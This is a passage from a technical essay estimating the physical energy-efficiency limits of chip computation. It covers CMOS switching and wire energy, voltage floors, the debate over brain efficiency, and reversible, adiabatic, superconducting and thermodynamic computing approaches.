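| Wire length per switch, L (nanometres) | 12.5 | 49 | 190 |
| Supply voltage, V (volts) | 0.1 | 0.245 | 0.6 |

The low and high values come from the cited work. The middle column is their geometric mean, which lies halfway between them on a logarithmic scale.

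Earlier estimates of Q range from 3 × 10^-20 to 6 × 10^-19 joules. Ho and colleagues rounded the top up to 10^-18, which makes their range 7 to 240 kT. The low end looks too low for a processor, because noise would push a bit across a 7 kT barrier about once in 1,400 attempts.

Ho and colleagues based the range for N on the 4-bit multiplier with 368 transistors. They trimmed this to 300, since designers can often save a few transistors by planning a circuit as a whole. Typically only about 10% of a chip's transistors switch in any clock cycle, which gives the low end of 30. The high end assumes that all 300 switch and that control circuits add ten times as many. They took the tenfold overhead from the H100, which has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle. Even if only a third of those serve 16-bit arithmetic, that third is ten times the roughly 4,800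 transistors in a simple 16-bit multiplier.

Wire capacitance has stayed near 2 × 10^-10 farads per metre since 2007, and the industry's 2022 roadmap projected no fall for another 15 years. The low end assumes a tenfold improvement, which is generous because better insulation between the wires could reduce capacitance by at most a factor of about four, and spacing the wires further apart makes the chip bigger.

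Ho and colleagues worked backwards from the H100's power use to estimate that it has roughly 240 nanometres of wire per switching transistor, about five times the distance between neighbouring transistor gates. On the roadmap, that distance shrinks only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. Keeping the same ratio gives the high end of the wire-length range, 190 nanometres. The low end is based on a hypothetical transistor 2.5 nanometres wide, with a gate that spans a single cell of the silicon crystal.

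The estimate leaves out leakage because it is negligible in FinFETs, transistors whose gate wraps around a raised fin of silicon. Based on measured FinFET leakage, a chip with 80 billion of them would lose about 0.01 watts while doing nothing. The same chip built with older flat transistors would lose 520 watts.

The estimate applies to digital chips that store bits as electric charge, lose the stored energy each time a bit switches, and keep memory separate from logic. It excludes adiabatic circuits, optical links, carbon nanotubes and chips that compute inside their memory.

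### A worked case

With the middle value of every input:

1. Switching takes 1.7 × 10^-19 × 300 = 5.2 × 10^-17 joules.
2. Each wire has a capacitance of 6.3 × 10^-11 × 49 × 10^-9 = 3.1 × 10^-18 farads.
3. Multiplying by V², which is 0.06, gives 1.8 × 10^-19 joules per wire, or 5.5 × 10^-17 joules for 300 wires.
4. The total is 1.07 × 10^-16 joules, so one joule is enough for 9.3 × 10^15 operations.

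Ho and colleagues did not use middle values. They drew thousands of random combinations from the ranges and found a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule, about half the result above. The random draws give a lower figure because the larger of the two terms dominates the sum. If a draw has wasteful wires, efficient transistors cannot make up for it. (Anyone repeating the calculation should know that their table gives 1.3 × 10^18 operations per joule as the best case for wires alone, while their inputs give 1.3 × 10^19.)

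The middle values already describe a very demanding device. At 0.245 volts, switching a transistor for 1.7 × 10^-19 joules means moving about four electrons, compared with about 600 in the 5-nanometre transistor discussed earlier. To keep noise from causing more than one error in 10^15, an abruptly charged wire also has to store about 126 kT. The worked case loses 86 kT per switch, counting both the transistor and its wire, so it stores only 43 kT. Meeting the error standard would take about three times as much energy and lower the result to about 3 × 10^15 operations per joule, slightly below the simulated average.

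Counting gates alone gave a much higher limit for 4-bit operations, 5.4 × 10^16 per joule. The elevenfold difference arises because the worked case uses 2.8 times as much energy for switching, the wires double the total, and the random draws halve the efficiency again.

### The room left at matching precision

Ho and colleagues assume that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, so their 4-bit limit of 4.7 × 10^15 becomes 2.9 × 10^14 at 16 bits, 207 times what the H100 achieves. They interpret this as a 50% chance that improvement will stop before a factor of about 200. Their results have a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five, and in a summary of the work they estimate that chips could still improve by 50 to 1,000 times.

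The next table applies their limit to AMD's MI455X.

| Precision | CMOS limit, per joule | MI455X, per joule | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 4.7 × 10^15 | 1.6 × 10^13 | 290 times (2.5 orders) |
| 8-bit | 1.2 × 10^15 | 8.1 × 10^12 | 150 times (2.2 orders) |
| 16-bit | 2.9 × 10^14 | 2.0 × 10^12 | 150 times (2.2 orders) |

NVIDIA's Rubin has slightly more room left in each row. At 8 bits, the older H100 had room for a factor of about 420.

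The 4-bit row has more room for improvement because the MI455X only doubles its speed when it goes from 8 bits to 4, while the square rule predicts a fourfold gain. Future designs may achieve the rest of that gain. But the square rule may also fail for such short numbers, since the energy used by control circuits and running totals does not shrink with the multiplier.

The usual mistake is to divide the 4-bit limit by a 16-bit measurement. For the H100, that would give 3,400 instead of 207.

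### Why the voltage cannot fall much further

Wire energy depends on the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage saves energy, but the transistor limits how low it can go. A transistor controls current by raising and lowering an energy barrier in the electrons' path, and some electrons always have enough thermal energy to cross the raised barrier. The fraction that crosses falls as exp(−qV/kT), where q is the electron's charge and V is the voltage that raises the barrier. Cutting the current tenfold therefore takes a voltage of (kT/q) ln 10, which is 60 millivolts at 300 kelvin. Engineers call this the limit of 60 millivolts per decade, and changing an ordinary transistor's shape or material cannot overcome it.

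A chip needs its transistors to carry far more current when on than when off. Under the 60-millivolt rule, a swing of 0.5 volts can change the current by a factor of at most about 200 million, compared with about 2,000 for 0.2 volts and only 46 for 0.1 volts.

Estimates of the lowest usable voltage depend on what the chip has to do.

- **36 millivolts** is the theoretical minimum for a switch to work at all, from a calculation by Swanson and Meindl. For an ideal transistor it equals 2(kT/q) ln 2. (Ho and colleagues' version of the general formula lacks its logarithm, and as printed it gives 104 millivolts.) At this voltage the on and off currents differ only fourfold.
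- **0.2 volts** uses the least energy in simulated circuits such as a 16-bit multiplier. Below that, the circuit runs so slowly that it loses more to leakage than it saves in switching.
- **0.5 volts** is one estimate for practical chips, with 0.2 volts to keep leakage low and another 0.3 to drive enough current.

*Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) also puts the minimum voltage at about 0.2 volts and notes that simple circuits have reached it. Going from today's 0.7 volts to 0.2 would cut wire energy twelvefold, but circuits would run much more slowly. Going to 0.5 volts would only halve wire energy. Ho and colleagues let the voltage go as low as 0.1 volts in their simulation, so some of their samples are probably too optimistic, especially since the simulation leaves out leakage.

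Cooling loosens the rule, because the 60-millivolt figure falls in proportion to the absolute temperature. If engineers could lower the supply voltage in the same proportion, a chip at 77 kelvin would use about a fifteenth of the energy it uses at room temperature. Even an ideal refrigerator would raise total electricity use to 3.9 times the chip's own, so the overall saving would be fourfold at best.

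### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one input of the worked case at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Input changed | Operations per joule, worst value | Operations per joule, best value |
|---|---|---|
| Switches per operation | 9.3 × 10^14 | 9.3 × 10^16 |
| Supply voltage | 2.6 × 10^15 | 1.6 × 10^16 |
| Energy per switch | 2.8 × 10^15 | 1.6 × 10^16 |
| Wire length | 3.7 × 10^15 | 1.5 × 10^16 |
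| Wire capacitance | 4.4 × 10^15 | 1.4 × 10^16 |

The number of switches matters most because it multiplies the energy used by both the transistors and the wires. Each accounts for about half of the total, so improving only one can at most roughly double efficiency.

Designers also have more control over the number of switches than over anything else in the table. Ho and colleagues point out that GPUs and TPUs share control logic among many arithmetic units, which lowers the overhead for each operation but narrows what the chip can do. Markov cites a 500-fold improvement in efficiency from chips built only to decode video. AI accelerators have already done much of this specialising.

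In a pessimistic case, wire capacitance never improves, wires shrink only as far as the industry roadmap expects, and the voltage stops at 0.5 volts. With 300 switches per operation, the limit is 3.4 × 10^14 4-bit operations per joule, only about 20 times better than the MI455X, and nearly all the energy goes into the wires. An improvement of 200 times or more would need new devices, with shorter wires and lower voltages than the industry has planned.

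### What the model leaves out

The most important omission is data movement. Ho and colleagues treat the short wires inside an arithmetic unit as typical, but a real chip also has to fetch numbers from memory. With the middle values for capacitance and voltage, sending one bit one millimetre takes 3.8 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules). Moving two 4-bit numbers that far would take about 30 femtojoules, as much energy as 280 of the operations in the worked case. A chip near the limit would therefore have to reuse each number hundreds of times for every millimetre it travels.

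Long wires also need extra circuits. A thin wire's high resistance slows signals, so designers break it into segments joined by repeaters, which are gates that only strengthen the signal. Markov reports that repeaters made up 50 to 80% of the gates in high-performance chips, and that wires and repeaters together used 30 to 60% of the energy. The tenfold overhead at the top of Ho and colleagues' range may include this, but the low end is too small to. Markov also reports that delivering power across the chip loses another 10 to 20%, even with good design.

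Other limits that Markov discusses affect speed more than efficiency. The tightest comes from the geometry of parallel computing. In t steps, a signal can reach only processors within a distance proportional to t. On a flat chip, about t² processors are that close, and each can do t steps of work, so the total is at most about t³. A job requiring 10^12 steps of work would take at least about 10,000 steps on a flat chip, however many processors it had. Stacking processors in three dimensions lowers this to about 1,000, but only if the stack can be as tall as it is wide, because with just a few extra layers the total work still grows as t³.

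Finally, many of the problems in laying out a chip are too hard to solve exactly, so engineers settle for good approximations. Better methods can still bring large savings. Markov cites an improved way of choosing the size of each gate, which cut power use in Intel chips by 30%. It is unclear how large such savings could get because, as he notes, researchers know little about the limits of design methods.

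His review gives reasons to expect some estimates to be too pessimistic and others too optimistic. Engineers used lasers with a wavelength of 193 nanometres to make chips of the 14-nanometre generation, although the classical formula for focusing light implies that such lasers can't print features smaller than about 69 nanometres. They did it by distorting the pattern in advance to cancel the blur. But processors of the 45-nanometre generation ran at only 3 to 4 gigahertz, after the industry had forecast 10.

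### A check against the brain

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. It has roughly 10^14 synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another, and each handles about one signal per second on average. The brain therefore handles about 5 × 10^12 synaptic signals per joule. If each signal counted as one 4-bit operation, the MI455X at its peak would already be three times as efficient as the brain, and a chip at the CMOS limit would be more than 900 times as efficient.

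The comparison between computers and the brain is loose. A comment under *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) explains that anyone can check how many FLOPs a machine performs, but a synaptic signal has no such precise meaning. Even if every synapse were as efficient as possible, another design might do the brain's job with far fewer signals.

The chip's figure also leaves out memory, which the brain stores in its synapses. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), Jacob Cannell estimated that a neural network the size of the brain would need about 1,000 GPUs of the time just for storage. Those GPUs could run about 1,000 copies of the network at once on a megawatt, or a kilowatt per copy, which is 50 times the brain's power.

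Cannell's main argument was that no conventional hardware could do much better than the brain. If he were right, the CMOS estimate would be far too optimistic.

1. A switch that loses its energy each time needs about one electronvolt (39 kT) to be reliable, or a tenth of that if a design can tolerate frequent errors.
2. A wire is like a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long. Each tile passes the bit to the next and loses as much energy as a switch.
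3. Sending a bit one millimetre therefore takes about 100 femtojoules, or 10 at low voltage with complex error correction. Measured values for wires on real chips are similar.
4. The brain has about a billion metres of nerve fibre, carrying an average of about 10 bits per second. At 100 femtojoules per millimetre, this takes about one watt.
5. A synapse multiplies signals by analog means, which takes about 100,000 charged particles for 8-bit precision. All the synapses together need 0.1 to 1 watt.

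The brain would then be within about a factor of ten of the minimum for its size. Cannell estimated that GPUs are one to two orders of magnitude from their own minimum. He was arguing against the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had estimated that the brain is about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit and took this as a sign of how far machines could surpass it.

### Whether wires have a minimum energy

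The second step drew the most criticism. In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, DaemonicSigil (2023) argued that moving a bit has no minimum energy because it does not erase the bit. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and whoever stops it can recover the energy used to set it moving. DaemonicSigil also argued that a machine could recover most of the energy used to make a bit reliable.

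Cannell answered that he had meant only conventional computers, which lose that energy, and agreed that he should say so more carefully. The qualification matters a great deal, because for an 8-bit multiplication Cannell's analog estimate was about 6,000 electronvolts, while DaemonicSigil's thermodynamic minimum was below 0.32. For machines that lose their signal energy, the minimum is about 290 electronvolts, based on the 320-gate multiplier at 35 kT per gate. The analog synapse uses some 20 times that.

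Other critics disputed the tile model itself. A physicist commenting on Cannell's post pointed out that ordinary capacitance explains the energy of chip wires without involving Landauer's limit. A wire with 1.3 × 10^-10 farads per metre, charged to one volt, stores about 70 femtojoules per millimetre, and this energy falls with the square of the voltage. Cannell found it hard to believe that his model could give the same capacitance by chance.

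In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, Steven Byrnes (2023) thought it was a coincidence. In his example, the voltage on a wire a tenth of a millimetre long rises over a tenth of a nanosecond. A signal crosses the wire so quickly that the voltage rises everywhere at once. The wire never holds a row of separate bits, so there is nothing to erase in any tile. Another commenter traced the tiles to papers by the engineers Ralph Cavin and Victor Zhirnov, who used tiles to describe the most densely packed switches possible. Their energy per tile came from copying one switch's output to several others. For long wires, they used the standard capacitance formula.

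Two cables offer a direct test of the supposed minimum. Ten-gigabit Ethernet sends data 100 metres over copper using 2 to 5 watts at each end, or 2 to 5 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, which is below Cannell's lower figure of 10. A forum user called spxtr calculated the loss in 100 metres of rigid coaxial cable carrying one watt at 5 gigahertz. The cable turns 0.906 watts into heat and could in theory carry 160 billion bits per second, so it loses about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, roughly a 200th of Cannell's figure. Real equipment would not reach the theoretical data rate, but the margin is large enough to allow for that.

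Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel had organised a contest to check the argument. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023) offered to reward serious technical engagement, whichever side it favoured. The contest drew more than a hundred comments. Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Ege Erdil, a co-author of the CMOS model, won $150 each, and Cannell paid part of the prize money. In the award post, Gietelink Oldenziel wrote that he had started out sympathetic to Cannell and now thought the tile model was probably invalid. He described himself as a layman, so the calculations are better evidence than his opinion.

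Cannell later regretted calling his limit "fundamental" and restated it as a trade-off. Thicker wires and larger signals use less energy per bit, but they take up more space, and some alternatives are slower. He still thought it significant that evolution and chip engineers had arrived at similar energies per millimetre. The weaker claim about a trade-off is reasonable, since coaxial cable would never fit on a chip, but it does not set a minimum energy for wires.

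It is also doubtful that the brain is close to a limit. One commenter in the prize thread asked how a signal that uses about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules, and requires thousands of ions to be pumped back across a membrane, could be within a factor of a thousand of the minimum energy. Cannell replied that precise analog multiplication needs many particles, but this explains the brain's energy use only if the multiplication has to be analog. David Wolpert, who co-wrote the work on circuits described earlier, also expects the machinery that carries a bit along a nerve fibre to be very far from the theoretical limit, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020).

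For chips, the useful result of the dispute is Byrnes's explanation of why wires waste so much energy. A signal on a wire needs less than a millivolt to stand out from thermal noise, while a transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably. Chips use the higher voltage for both. Energy grows with the square of the voltage, so wires could in principle use up to a million times less energy.

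Most of that saving is available only on long wires. An abruptly charged wire must store 126 kT whatever its length, and a longer wire can store it at a lower voltage because it has more capacitance. At today's capacitance, a one-millimetre wire needs only 2.3 millivolts, so running it at 0.7 volts uses about 90,000 times more energy than it needs to overcome noise. A 49-nanometre wire needs about 0.33 volts, so lowering its voltage would cut its energy use less than fivefold. Low-voltage signalling would therefore help most with memory traffic, which the CMOS model leaves out.

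To use such low voltages, engineers would need either a tiny voltage converter at each transistor or a different kind of switch. Byrnes describes several candidates. A group at IBM worked on converters made from pairs of piezoelectric blocks, which change shape under a voltage and produce a voltage when squeezed, but seems to have dropped the project. A microscopic mechanical switch could respond to a few millivolts if its moving part carried the charge of hundreds of electrons, though such parts may stick or wear out. Magnetic switches are fast, but their on and off states are still too similar. Byrnes believes some of these approaches are physically sound but does not expect them in commercial chips soon.

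Cannell's figures would change the CMOS estimate less than the dispute might suggest. He estimates that GPUs can improve by only one to two orders of magnitude, but he assumes a better chip would do all the same switching, whereas Ho and colleagues allow for fewer switches per operation. If wires had to use at least 10 femtojoules per millimetre, the worked case would fall from 9.3 × 10^15 to 5 × 10^15 operations per joule. At 100 femtojoules, roughly what chip wires use now, it would fall to 6.6 × 10^14, still about 40 times what the MI455X achieves at 4 bits.

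## Decide whether computing without erasing raises the limit

A machine that recovers its signal energy and avoids erasing bits could exceed the limit of about 10^16 8-bit operations per joule for ordinary logic. In theory, this could cut the energy use of silicon at room temperature by two to three orders of magnitude. The chips described below have cut it by a factor of 1.4 to 2.5.

### Gates that can run backwards

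An ordinary AND gate cannot run backwards, because an output of 0 could have come from three pairs of inputs. A reversible gate produces a different output for each combination of inputs. The Toffoli gate, the best-known example, has three inputs, A, B and C, and three outputs. A and B pass through unchanged, and C flips only if A and B are both 1.

| A, B, C in | A, B, C out |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
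| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

The Toffoli gate only swaps the last two combinations, so a second Toffoli gate undoes the first. The third output is A AND B if C starts at 0, NOT C if A and B are both 1, and a copy of B if A is 1 and C is 0. Toffoli gates can therefore carry out any computation on bits, since these three operations are enough to build it.

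The drawback is that a long calculation fills the memory with leftover bits. Each AND needs a fresh 0 and leaves A and B behind alongside the answer. Erasing these leftovers would release the heat that the reversible gates had avoided.

### Clearing memory without erasing it

Bennett's 1973 method clears the leftover intermediate results by running the calculation backwards. Suppose a circuit must check whether four bits A, B, C and D are all 1.

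1. A Toffoli gate writes A AND B into a scratch bit P, which starts at 0.
2. Another writes C AND D into a scratch bit Q, which also starts at 0.
3. A third writes P AND Q, the answer, into a separate bit.
4. Repeating the second gate returns Q to 0, and repeating the first returns P to 0.

This takes five gates instead of three and leaves only the inputs and the answer.

The simple version of the method needs memory for every intermediate result. In *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, Thumann and Soloveichik (2026) describe how a machine can use less memory by repeating some steps. They treat a calculation as a chain of steps and let the machine store checkpoints, which are copies of its complete state. The machine can create or remove a checkpoint reversibly only while it still has the previous one.

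With room for four checkpoints, a four-step calculation takes seven moves. The machine creates checkpoints 1, 2, 3 and 4, then removes 3, 2 and 1. With room for only three, it takes nine moves:

- create 1, create 2, remove 1
- create 3, create 4, remove 3
- create 1 again, remove 2, remove 1

In a later version of Bennett's method, each extra checkpoint doubles the length of calculation the machine can handle but triples the number of moves. Twenty-one checkpoints are enough for about a million steps, which take 3.5 billion moves, or about 3,300 moves per step. Knill's scheduling method needs fewer moves, but long calculations that use little memory are still slow.

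### Charging wires slowly

Reversible gates save almost no energy if the circuit still charges its wires abruptly. In ordinary logic, charging a wire of capacitance C from a fixed voltage V loses ½CV² of energy, whatever the resistance. Adiabatic switching reduces this loss by raising the supply voltage gradually, so the wire's voltage stays close to it. Engineers call this supply a power clock because it also sets the circuit's timing.

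1. Charging the wire to V takes a charge of CV. Spread evenly over a time t, that is a current of CV/t.
2. A current I flowing through a resistance R produces heat at a rate of I²R, which here equals C²V²R/t².
3. Over the time t, the total heat is (RC/t)CV².

This holds when t is much longer than RC, the time the wire needs to respond. Lowering the voltage just as gradually returns the charge to the supply, with the same small loss. Each transition therefore loses t/(2RC) times less energy than in ordinary logic. If RC is 10 picoseconds and the ramp lasts 1 nanosecond, the loss is 0.01CV² instead of 0.5CV², which is 50 times less.

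Computing this way is slower. A full cycle consists of a ramp up, a pause, a ramp down and another pause. If each step takes a nanosecond, the clock runs at 250 megahertz, about a seventh of the H100's clock frequency.

Adiabatic logic also reduces a whole circuit's energy loss by much less than a factor of 50. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, points out that an ordinary wire loses energy only when its value changes, whereas adiabatic logic charges its wires in every cycle. Most adiabatic designs use two wires for each bit, one for the value and one for its opposite, and charge one of them in each cycle. In the example above, the pair loses 0.02CV² per cycle. An ordinary wire that changes in half of all cycles loses an average of 0.25CV² per cycle, which is 12.5 times as much as the pair. An ordinary wire that changes in one cycle out of ten loses only 2.5 times as much as the pair.

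Running more slowly helps only until leakage takes over. Thornton gives the loss of a real adiabatic circuit as the sum of three parts:

E(t) ≈ (RC/t)CV² + a fixed residue + leakage power × t

Without the residue, which comes from imperfect transistors and clocks, the loss is lowest when the first and last parts are equal. If C is 10^-16 farads, V is 0.7 volts, and each wire leaks about 1.25 × 10^-13 watts, as little as one of the FinFETs in the CMOS estimate, the best ramp lasts about 60 nanoseconds. It reduces the loss per transition by a factor of about 1,600, or 400 for a wire that changes in half of all cycles. The clock then runs at about 4 megahertz. With a hundred times more leakage, both factors are ten times smaller. eeNews Europe reports that academic publications give a theoretical gain of more than 1,000 times, which fits the more optimistic figure of 1,600.

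### What an erasure costs in a real circuit

CMOS switching uses roughly a million times more energy than Landauer's limit, kT ln 2, but Thornton shows that erasing bits still matters in adiabatic logic. To recover the charge on a wire, the circuit has to connect the wire to the falling power clock, and the right connection depends on the wire's value. If the circuit has lost that information, it can only discharge the wire abruptly, so the erasure dissipates the full switching energy, CV², rather than kT ln 2.

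In the example with 1-nanosecond ramps, one such erasure loses as much energy as 100 slow transitions. Reversibility is therefore worth having even when a chip's energy use is far above Landauer's limit.

In the 8-bit multiplier, 320 gates each drive one wire that changes half the time, so ordinary logic loses 80CV² per multiplication. Charging and discharging the same wires slowly loses 6.4CV². If the multiplier still erases ten bits at the end, that adds 10CV², so the overall saving is about fivefold. Slower ramps can't raise the saving above eightfold. To save more, a chip would have to erase less often, for example by keeping its inputs until it had finished a whole matrix multiplication.

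The extra reversible steps needed to avoid erasure also lose energy, so avoiding every erasure is not always best either. Thumann and Soloveichik calculated which mixture of erasing and reversible computing loses the least energy. If an erasure loses less energy than one reversible move, the machine should always erase. If it loses 50 times as much, the ratio of CV² to the 0.02CV² lost in a slow charge and discharge, a machine with eight checkpoints should run 22 steps reversibly and then erase one checkpoint.

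By their formulas, this schedule uses as much energy per step as 5.6 reversible moves, compared with 51 if the machine erases every old checkpoint. Energy use falls ninefold, although the number of erasures falls 22-fold. When an erasure uses only five times as much energy as a reversible move, a schedule with the fewest possible erasures can use more energy than one that erases everything. The calculation leaves out the energy needed to run the clock and to store and move bits.

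### Converting ordinary circuits

Engineers have mostly designed adiabatic circuits by hand, which limits their size. RENESIS, the program Thornton's paper introduces, takes an ordinary circuit and produces a reversible adiabatic one with the same function. It tries changes to the design, checks that the circuit still gives the right answers, and keeps the changes that lower one of its two energy estimates without raising the other.

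The design that uses the least energy can have more gates than the alternatives. A signal has to charge the control terminal of every transistor it feeds, so the number of times the circuit uses each signal matters more than the number of gates. Existing programs for designing reversible circuits are mainly built for quantum computing and minimise other quantities, which Thornton found to be poor guides to energy.

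Optional extra passes improved 15 of the 19 circuits he had set aside for testing, and the median circuit used 9% less energy. That saving is relative to the program's default output, so it does not show how the circuits compare with ordinary CMOS. The estimates also leave out the energy needed to generate and distribute the power clock.

### What test chips have measured

Chips that recover some of their charge have existed for decades. Sathe, Kim and colleagues (2005), in *Fast, efficient, recovering, and irreversible*, described two that gave up reversibility to make the design more practical. *Energy-Efficient GHz-Class Charge-Recovery Logic* reports a later chip with built-in inductors. It recovered 60% of its charge at 850 megahertz, which would cut energy use by a factor of 2.5 if nothing else lost energy. In simulations, multipliers of the same type were five times as efficient as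 ordinary ones but took three times as long to produce a result.

That simulation used a demanding baseline, an ordinary multiplier already running at the voltage that minimised its energy use. Many claims for adiabatic logic instead rely on comparisons with an ordinary chip at full speed, which leave out the energy that ordinary chips also save when they slow down.

The London company Vaire Computing has built the best-known recent chip, Ice River. In May, Kahn (2025) reported in *Fortune* that the company expected to halve the electricity that many computations need, based on first tests of its components. But in Vaire's August test, the chip used only about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*.

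Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports that Vaire measured an energy recovery factor of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, where simulations had predicted 2. Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* defines this factor as the energy that drives the logic divided by the energy lost in each cycle. The adder therefore recovered 29% of its energy, in line with the reported 30% saving. The array, which does no computing, recovered 44%.

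Ice River uses an older 22-nanometre manufacturing process and runs at 500 megahertz. Vaire's chief technology officer, Hannah Earley, told eeNews Europe that the company had concentrated on the power clock and kept the logic simple. Vaire aims to make its second chip competitive with ordinary designs on performance, power and area.

Earley also argues that slower chips suit AI, because AI work divides easily among many processors. She told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts energy by a factor of four. That factor applies to a chip's power, because at half speed each operation loses half as much energy and the chip does half as many operations per second. She adds that twice as many chips then do the same work for half the power.

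The same rule applies to larger savings. As long as the loss is proportional to 1/t, using a tenth of the energy for the same total output takes ten times as many chips. Cooler chips can sit closer together, which partly compensates by shortening the distance data has to travel (Quanta Magazine, 2025), but an operator still has to buy the extra chips.

### The power supply as a bottleneck

Adiabatic logic needs a power supply that can take energy back. In *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, DeBenedictis (2026) argues that this is why about a dozen research programmes built working adiabatic test chips but none led to a commercial product. A reversible version of a 100-watt chip still needs roughly the same flow of energy into its circuits, but most of this energy flows out again, usually into an inductor, a coiled or winding wire that stores energy in a magnetic field. If the inductor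 wastes much of this energy, efficient logic makes little difference to the total used.

DeBenedictis calculated the energy saving for a chip of one square centimetre that uses 100 watts at 1 gigahertz. With copper inductors built on top of the logic, the saving could be at most a factor of 6 or 13, depending on the shape of the winding. These limits assume that the inductors are the only source of loss.

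He proposes replacing them with kinetic inductors, which are superconducting wires that store energy mainly in the motion of their electrons. They waste very little energy and can sit close together, because they don't depend on magnetic fields that spread into their surroundings. He has simulated a circuit with such a supply but has not built it. In the simulation, the circuit recycled 29/30 of its energy each cycle.

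The amount of energy kinetic inductors can store limits where they would be useful. With the material he considers, one layer can supply at most about 2.7 watts per square centimetre at 1 gigahertz. That is enough for Horse Ridge, a chip that controls quantum bits at 4 kelvin and gives off 10 to 165 milliwatts. An accelerator such as NVIDIA's B200 would need hundreds of layers.

### Counting the refrigerator

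Superconducting parts have to stay cold. Daniel Loss (2026) assumes in *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence* that a refrigerator operating at 4 kelvin removes about 3 milliwatts of heat for each watt of electricity. It therefore uses about 330 watts for every watt of heat the chip gives off, four to five times as much as an ideal refrigerator would.

A 30-fold saving is too small to justify moving an ordinary chip to 4 kelvin. The saving is worthwhile for Horse Ridge, which has to be cold anyway, because removing its 165 milliwatts of heat takes about 55 watts. At 77 kelvin, the power needed by even an ideal refrigerator would reduce a 30-fold saving to less than eightfold. DeBenedictis notes that suitable superconductors exist for that temperature.

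The most developed superconducting approach is the adiabatic quantum-flux-parametron, or AQFP. It stores a bit as the direction of a current around a small superconducting loop. A slowly rising control current turns the loop's single energy well into two, and a weak input signal tips the loop towards one of them. Because the well changes shape gradually, the loop loses very little energy. Thornton found that AQFP has better open design software than any adiabatic technology based on CMOS. Published energy figures for AQFP usually cover only the cold circuit, excluding cooling, so they must be multiplied by about 330 for a fair comparison with a room-temperature chip.

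Another superconducting device would keep part of its advantage after counting the energy used for refrigeration. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, reports on a memory bit that stores information in a tiny whirlpool of current at about 4 kelvin. Flipping it takes an estimated five times the physical minimum. If that means Landauer's limit at 4 kelvin, a flip uses 1.9 × 10^-22 joules, and refrigeration raises this to about 6 × 10^-20 joules. This is 22 times Landauer's limit at room temperature but still less than half of the 35 kT that ordinary logic needs for reliability. A claimed million-fold advantage over current chips would shrink to about 3,000-fold. These figures cover a single bit, and a usable memory would also need circuits to address and read its bits.

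### Logic made from spins

Daniel Loss proposes a reversible gate that moves almost no charge. It stores each bit in the spin of a single particle, which acts like a tiny magnet pointing up or down. Three of these particles sit in a row on a chip made of germanium and silicon. Voltage pulses make the middle particle hop back and forth between two positions where its spin turns about different axes. The pulses are timed so that its spin ends up reversed only if both neighbours represent 1. This is a Toffoli gate, and the bits hold ordinary 0s and 1s before and after each operation.

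The gate exists only in simulation, although experiments have demonstrated several of its ingredients. At the energy losses assumed for an existing device, one operation would take 4.8 × 10^-21 joules at 4 kelvin, about 125 times Landauer's limit at that temperature. Including the energy used for refrigeration, Loss estimates that the gate would use about 100 times less energy than a Toffoli gate made from the best possible CMOS switches. With improved parts, he estimates that it would use about 30,000 times less.

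The simulated gate fails in up to 0.53% of operations, so it needs error correction. The paper's scheme applies threefold majority voting four times over, which multiplies the number of gates by 81. If energy use grows by the same factor, the 100-fold advantage almost disappears and the 30,000-fold advantage falls to about 370-fold.

The energy used by the equipment that produces the pulses is another problem. By Loss's own estimate, this equipment uses less energy than the error-corrected gates only if at least five million cells share each source. The gate is also slow. One operation takes 172 nanoseconds, or more than 300 cycles of the H100's clock.

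### Letting noise do the calculation

Thermodynamic computing works with thermal noise instead of suppressing it. Rolandi and colleagues describe how a noisy device can invert a matrix, a common task in statistics and machine learning. When heat jostles two beads held by springs, stiffer springs keep the beads closer to their resting places, so measuring how far they wander gives the inverse of the stiffness. Electrical circuits can do the same with fluctuating voltages.

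Suppose the matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). An operator sets the springs so that the energy, in suitable units, is x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂², where x₁ and x₂ are the positions of the beads. After the beads reach thermal equilibrium, the operator records their positions many times and averages the products.

- The average of x₁² is 2/3 kT, and so is the average of x₂².
- The average of x₁x₂ is −1/3 kT.

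Dividing by kT gives the inverse matrix, with rows (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3). The device can also solve equations. Pulling on the first bead with a force of 3 moves the average positions to x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −1, which solve 2x₁ + x₂ = 3 and x₁ + 2x₂ = 0.

High accuracy takes many samples, because the error shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of their number. Measuring the average of x₁² to within 1%, for example, takes about 20,000 independent samples, and matching 8-bit precision takes about 130,000. The method is more attractive when the user wants the random samples themselves, as in some AI models that generate images.

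Two American startups are building such hardware. Normal Computing used a circuit board with eight coupled noisy circuits to invert eight-by-eight matrices, and in 2025 it announced that it had sent its first chip design to be manufactured. Extropic has made prototype circuits that output random bits with adjustable odds. It claimed in 2025 that a larger system of this kind could match a GPU on a simple image-generation task using about one ten-thousandth of the energy. That figure comes from a model of a system the company had not yet built, and the test images were very small.

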